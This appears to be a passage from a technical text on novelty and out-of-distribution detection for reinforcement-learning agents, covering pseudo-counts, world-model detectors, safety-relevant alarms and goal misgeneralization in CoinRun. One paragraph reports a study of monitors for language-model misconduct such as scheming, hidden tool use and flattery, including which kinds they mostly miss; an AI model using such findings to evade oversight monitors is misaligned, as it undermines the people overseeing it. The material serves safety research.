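Suppose a program decides when the pump's motor runs. At first the motor runs half the time, and its running temperatures have a density of about 0.06 per degree, as before. A new policy saves electricity by running the motor only 5% of the time. The density of running temperatures drops to about 0.006 per degree, so at ε = 0.01 they all become ε-novel, although the motor hasn't changed.

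Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, found this problem in an agent that learned to cross a small simulated map from left to right through a door. The agent had no reason to turn round, so it had almost no experience of the door's other side. In a later test, the only real change was a goal that had stopped working, but the detector also flagged ordinary views that the agent had rarely met, and its accuracy was 49%. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 91%.

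Training data usually mix states from many successive policies. A detector fitted to all these states accepts those that only the less skilled early policies visited, whereas one fitted to the final policy's states flags them as novel. The full mixture is better for judging whether the agent has ever trained in a state, although its network may since have forgotten what it learned there.

### How much dependent states reveal

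The dependence between successive readings, which the finite-sample results left out, can cost a great deal of information. Suppose the motor has a 0.5% chance each minute of switching from idle to running or back. It then stays in each mode for 200 minutes on average, and the correlation between its modes $k$ minutes apart is $\lambda^k$, with $\lambda=1-2\times0.005=0.99$. Compared with independent readings, these correlations multiply the variance of the estimated share of running time by

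$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^k=\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}=199.$$

The 43,200 readings therefore give about as much information about this share as 217 independent ones, roughly the number of times the motor switched during the month. The typical error in the share is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.24 if all the readings were independent. Recording every second would give 60 times as many readings but hardly any more information about the share. Correlation between readings reduces precision less for quantities that fluctuate faster.

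Dependence also makes false alarms come in runs, since one unusual period can trigger an alarm every minute for hours. Because successive states aren't exchangeable, the guarantee for conformal p-values doesn't apply to them. If an agent works in separate episodes, such as games, the technician can instead calibrate on the highest novelty score in each episode, because independent episodes under one policy are exchangeable. But 99 episodes then give only 99 calibration scores, however many states they contain, and a change of policy invalidates them all.

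### Pseudo-counts

An exploring agent needs to know how much experience it has of a state. It can't learn this from a density alone, because a density of 0.05 might rest on a hundred observations or a million. Exact visit counts don't help when states almost never repeat, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* derives a substitute from how much the density a model assigns to a state changes after the model trains on that state once more.

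Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model gives to state $x$, and $\rho'$ the probability after the model has learned from one more observation of $x$. If the model were an ordinary table of frequencies, $\rho$ would be the number of visits to $x$ divided by the total number of observations, and the extra observation would add 1 to both. The method assumes that some pseudo-count $\hat N$ and pseudo-total $\hat n$ behave in this way:

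$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

The first equation gives $\hat n=\hat N/\rho$. Inserting this into the second and rearranging gives

$$\hat N\left(\frac{\rho'}{\rho}-1\right)=1-\rho',\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

A state whose probability jumps after one observation was new to the model, and one whose probability hardly moves was familiar.

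For an ordinary frequency count, the formula should return the true number of visits. With $N$ visits in $n$ observations, $\rho=N/n$ and $\rho'=(N+1)/(n+1)$, so

$$1-\rho'=\frac{n-N}{n+1},\qquad \rho'-\rho=\frac{n-N}{n(n+1)}.$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives $n$, so $\hat N=n\rho=N$. For example, a state met 5 times in 500 observations has $\rho=0.01$ and $\rho'=6/501$, so its pseudo-count is exactly 5.

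The pseudo-count becomes useful when the model generalises from one state to another. If temperatures in the earlier motor example are rounded to tenths of a degree, so that each has a probability, the kernel estimate from the ten readings with a bandwidth of 0.5 gives 13 degrees a probability of 0.0022. One new reading at 13 raises this to 0.0092. The pseudo-count for 13 is therefore about 0.3, even though none of the ten readings is 13, because there are readings nearby at 12 and 14. At 7 degrees, which is in a gap between readings, the pseudo-count is practically zero.

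At 0.2 degrees the pseudo-count is 9.8, even though the file contains only five idle readings. A new reading there also raises the probability of the neighbouring tenths of a degree, so the probability of 0.2 itself rises only a little, and the formula gives a larger pseudo-count when the rise is smaller. The pseudo-counts here still rank states sensibly, but they aren't literal counts of visits.

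Their size also depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose each observation moves the probabilities a fraction $a$ of the way towards the state just seen, so that $\rho'=(1-a)\rho+a$. The formula then simplifies to

$$\hat N=\rho\,\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

If $a$ stays at 0.01, a state with probability 0.05 has a pseudo-count of about 5 however often the agent returns to it. If $a$ shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$, the probabilities become correct in the long run, but after a million observations the pseudo-counts are only a hundredth of the true counts. A frozen model doesn't change, so every state with positive probability has an infinite pseudo-count.

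The researchers tested the method on *Freeway*, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew in step with the true count, although the cars were in different places each time. It also rose slightly during a later waiting period, because the game looks partly the same whether the chicken is at the start or the far side. All the pseudo-counts were well below the true counts, which by the end were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side.

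In other games, the researchers added a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N+0.01}$ to the reward, so the agent earned more for reaching states with low pseudo-counts. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new state and 0.005 after 100 pseudo-visits. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, the agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Novelty changes the policy, which in turn changes $p$, so the states that attracted the agent gradually become less novel.

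### Random networks and neighbour counts

Random network distillation scores novelty without a density model. It uses a neural network with random, fixed weights to turn each state into a list of numbers, and trains another network to predict those numbers on the states the agent visits. The prediction error is the novelty score. It tends to be small where the agent has been often and large elsewhere, and it takes little computation even for images.

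Unlike a pseudo-count, the error has no natural unit, and how it generalises depends on the networks. Suppose both networks are linear and all the training states lie on the diagonal where temperature and vibration, measured in standard deviations, are equal. A predictor that is correct along part of that line is correct along all of it, so a wrecked motor with both readings at 10 has an error of zero. Principal component analysis has the same flaw. Nonlinear networks may avoid it, but the training data don't determine their error far from the visited states.

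Another approach counts neighbours. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) stores each visited state with the number of stored states within a fixed radius, including itself. It first standardises the readings so that one radius suits them all. With the ten temperatures and a radius of 1 degree, 12 and 14 each start with a count of 1. Adding 13 raises both counts to 2 and gives 13 a count of 3. The novelty score is 1 divided by the count, and looking it up takes no calculation because the counts are already stored.

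Dividing the neighbour count by $n$, the number of stored states, and by the volume of the neighbourhood gives an ordinary density estimate. Without the division by $n$, a state's novelty falls as the agent stores more states near it. A state with 3 neighbours among 100 stored states has the same estimated density as one with 300 among 10,000, but by neighbour count it is far less explored.

Yang and colleagues also show that novelty alone is a poor guide to where an agent should go. In their example, an agent starts each episode in one of two sealed rooms, usually the same one. The least visited places are in the other room, so an agent that aims for them walks into a wall. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply novelty by reachability, the average of $\gamma^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps to the goal and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Places in the other room then score zero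 because the agent can't reach them. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a place 10 steps away with a count of 50 scores 0.018, and one 100 steps away with a count of 2 scores 0.18.

### Familiar states after unfamiliar transitions

A density over single states ignores their order. Shuffling the technician's file would leave every state's density unchanged, even though the temperature would jump from minute to minute.

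Suppose the motor temperature follows a standard normal distribution and successive readings have a correlation of 0.99. The readings −1.5 and +1.5 both have a density of 0.13, well above a threshold of 0.05. But after −1.5, the next reading has an expected value of −1.485 and a standard deviation of 0.14. A jump to +1.5 is 21 standard deviations from that expected value, so the transition is novel even though the state is familiar. If a fault reduces the correlation to 0.5 without changing the distribution of individual readings, a detector that scores single states has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even if it uses the true density $p$.

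The density of a pair of successive states contains both kinds of information:

$$-\log p(s,s')=-\log p(s)-\log p(s'\mid s).$$

The first term measures how unusual the starting state $s$ is, and the second measures how unusual the next state $s'$ is given $s$. For an agent, the second term also depends on the action. Both terms are needed. A motor's temperature can rise to 6 degrees above its usual level in small steps, each ordinary given the one before, and only the first term shows how far it has drifted.

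### Comparing predictions with observations

Zollicoffer and colleagues detect novelty with a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. Their main model, DreamerV2, forms a description of the present from the history $h$ of the episode, then revises it after receiving the current image $x$. A large revision means the image didn't fit the prediction.

To decide what counts as large, they also run the model without the history. Let $D(hx\,\|\,h)$ be the divergence between the model's description based on history and image and its description based on history alone, and let $\varnothing$ stand for neither. The detector flags an observation when

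$$D(hx\,\|\,h)\;>\;D(hx\,\|\,\varnothing)-D(hx\,\|\,x).$$

The left side is the size of the revision. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its full description with the image alone than with neither the image nor the history. In a familiar situation the history predicts the present well, so the left side is small. An image that the model can't interpret tends to increase the left side and reduce the right. The rule therefore needs no threshold set by hand, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

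The researchers trained agents in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, then changed the environments and recorded 300 episodes after each change. In the unchanged environments, the rule raised false alarms at most 1% of the time. An older method, which compares observations with the predictions of several networks, had an average false alarm rate of 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robots, although the researchers had tuned its settings for each environment.

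The rule detected changes in appearance very well, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 when the cars in *Freeway* became invisible or changed colour. Results for altered physics varied widely, with an AUROC of 0.96 or more for changes in friction under a walking robot but about 0.51 for changes in damping on a four-legged one. On a simulated pole-balancing task, the older method detected disturbances after about 6 steps, compared with about 50 for the new rule. It was faster partly because it raised alarms more readily, with a false alarm rate as high as 68% on that task.

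### A guarantee based on transitions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect states that the agent rarely met in training and changes in how one state leads to another. Five autoencoders are trained to compress and rebuild each state, given the previous one. The rebuilding error tends to be large if the transition was rare in training. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors exceed a cut-off.

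The cut-off is the value that a chosen share δ of errors on normal transitions fall below. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ. But errors on normal transitions don't determine the errors on unfamiliar ones, so the claim also requires assuming that unfamiliar transitions tend to have errors at least as large as normal ones.

Even then, a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, as Prashant and colleagues acknowledge. With δ = 0.05 and a single autoencoder, the cut-off lies below 95% of the normal errors, so the detector would flag about 95% of normal transitions too. Requiring all five errors to exceed the cut-off reduces the false alarms, but it can also push the detection rate below 95%.

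The detector was tested in four simulated environments with 2,000 episodes each. Half of the episodes were unchanged, 500 had random disturbances to the agent's actions, and 500 had altered physical parameters, such as gravity or the length of a pole. The overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 for balancing a pole on a cart to 0.875 for a four-legged robot, and was 0.012 to 0.076 higher than that of the best competing method. For altered parameters alone, competing methods did slightly better in two of the four environments. These scores show that the errors help distinguish changed episodes from unchanged ones, but they don't test the guarantee, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

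### Does novelty track danger?

Operators usually care about unfamiliar states because an agent may do harm in them. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (*Can you trust your Agent?*, 2024) examined this connection with a simulated robot arm that had learned to carry a box to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then altered the box in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each alteration. They counted an episode as unsafe if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

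All 500 altered episodes were unfamiliar, but only 198 were unsafe. Three detectors measured, respectively, the distance to the nearest recorded state, the error in predicting several steps ahead, and the error in predicting the next state from the current state and action. All three separated altered from normal conditions about equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.89 or 0.90.

An alarm is useless once the box has fallen, so Haider and colleagues replayed each unsafe episode to find the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the accident. They set the thresholds so that 1% of normal steps raised an alarm. The table gives the share of preventable accidents in which an alarm came before that last moment.

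| Alteration | Successful episodes | Unsafe episodes | Timely alarms, nearest state | Timely alarms, next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 83% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 10% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 58% | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 92% | 75% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 18% | 29% |

The heavy box looks like any other until the arm lifts it, so the detector based on single states mostly missed it. The box near the edge is in an unusual place but behaves normally, and the same detector did better on it than the one based on dynamics. Averaged over the five alterations, the three detectors gave timely alarms for 52% to 65% of preventable accidents. On this test, they also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases where no intervention was necessary.

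This comparison is strict because a late alarm counts as a miss and an unnecessary alarm at any time counts against the detector. False alarms also accumulate over an episode. At a rate of 1% per step, about 40% of normal episodes with 50 independent steps would contain at least one. Even allowing for this strictness, the alarms were a poor guide to which unfamiliar episodes were dangerous, and Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are sensitive but not specific.

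Novelty can still reveal dangers that a safety check has missed. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe conversations with a language model and tested it on seven kinds of misconduct absent from its training data, including extreme flattery, hidden use of software tools and scheming. With thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations, the classifier caught 38.8% of the unsafe ones on average. Adding a novelty measure, the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal activations, raised this to 44.8%.

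The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, none of which the classifier alone had flagged. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced that figure to 7.6% and left the detection rate at 44.8%. Another novelty score, based on how poorly a language model predicts the text, caught 43.1% of the unsafe conversations and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili ones without any added Swahili data. Every version missed nearly all the conversations that contained insecure computer code, and the best combination caught only 1.8% of them.

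### Competently pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can also fail even though its skills still work. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a widely used example from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still avoids the enemies and jumps the gaps, but it runs past the coin to the right wall.

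The same kind of novelty can be harmless for an agent with slightly different experience. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. A coin in the middle of the level was still outside its training distribution, but the agent had learned the right goal.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help in unfamiliar states. The mentor was a second agent, trained with coins in random places, that supplied an action whenever the first one asked. Across 1,000 levels, rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action mostly triggered requests at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than these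 rules. Deep SVDD, a neural version of the smallest enclosing ball, did only about as well as random asking.

To find out whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two more rules on the altered levels. The rule based on the raw image triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule based on the agent's internal features did so in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mainly near ledges. The features apparently don't represent the coin at all, in which case no density over them could reveal that the coin had moved. In the raw image, the coin occupies so few pixels that its position hardly affects an overall novelty score.

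Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Deep SVDD and a detector based on disagreement between several networks again failed to beat choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple rules did best, one that asks when the agent's preferred action has a low probability and one that asks with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the state.

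The fixed-probability rule works without detecting the moved coin, because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer and so has more chances to ask for help. If the chance of asking is 0.5% per step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 22% chance of having asked, and one still in the level after 300 steps has a 78% chance. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, help would often come too late.

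Plaut also describes a theoretical result with Liaw that links novelty to danger by explicitly assuming that the reward for acting can't change abruptly between similar states. Suppose acting earns 1 point in a familiar state, doing nothing earns 0, and the reward for acting changes by at most 0.5 points per degree. Acting is then at least as good as doing nothing in every state within 2 degrees, but further away it may be excellent or disastrous. Their algorithm explores outwards from the familiar state and does nothing where the possible loss is too great. In CoinRun, moving a few yellow pixels cuts the agent's reward from 10 to 0, so if pixels measure similarity, this assumption makes only a tiny region safe.
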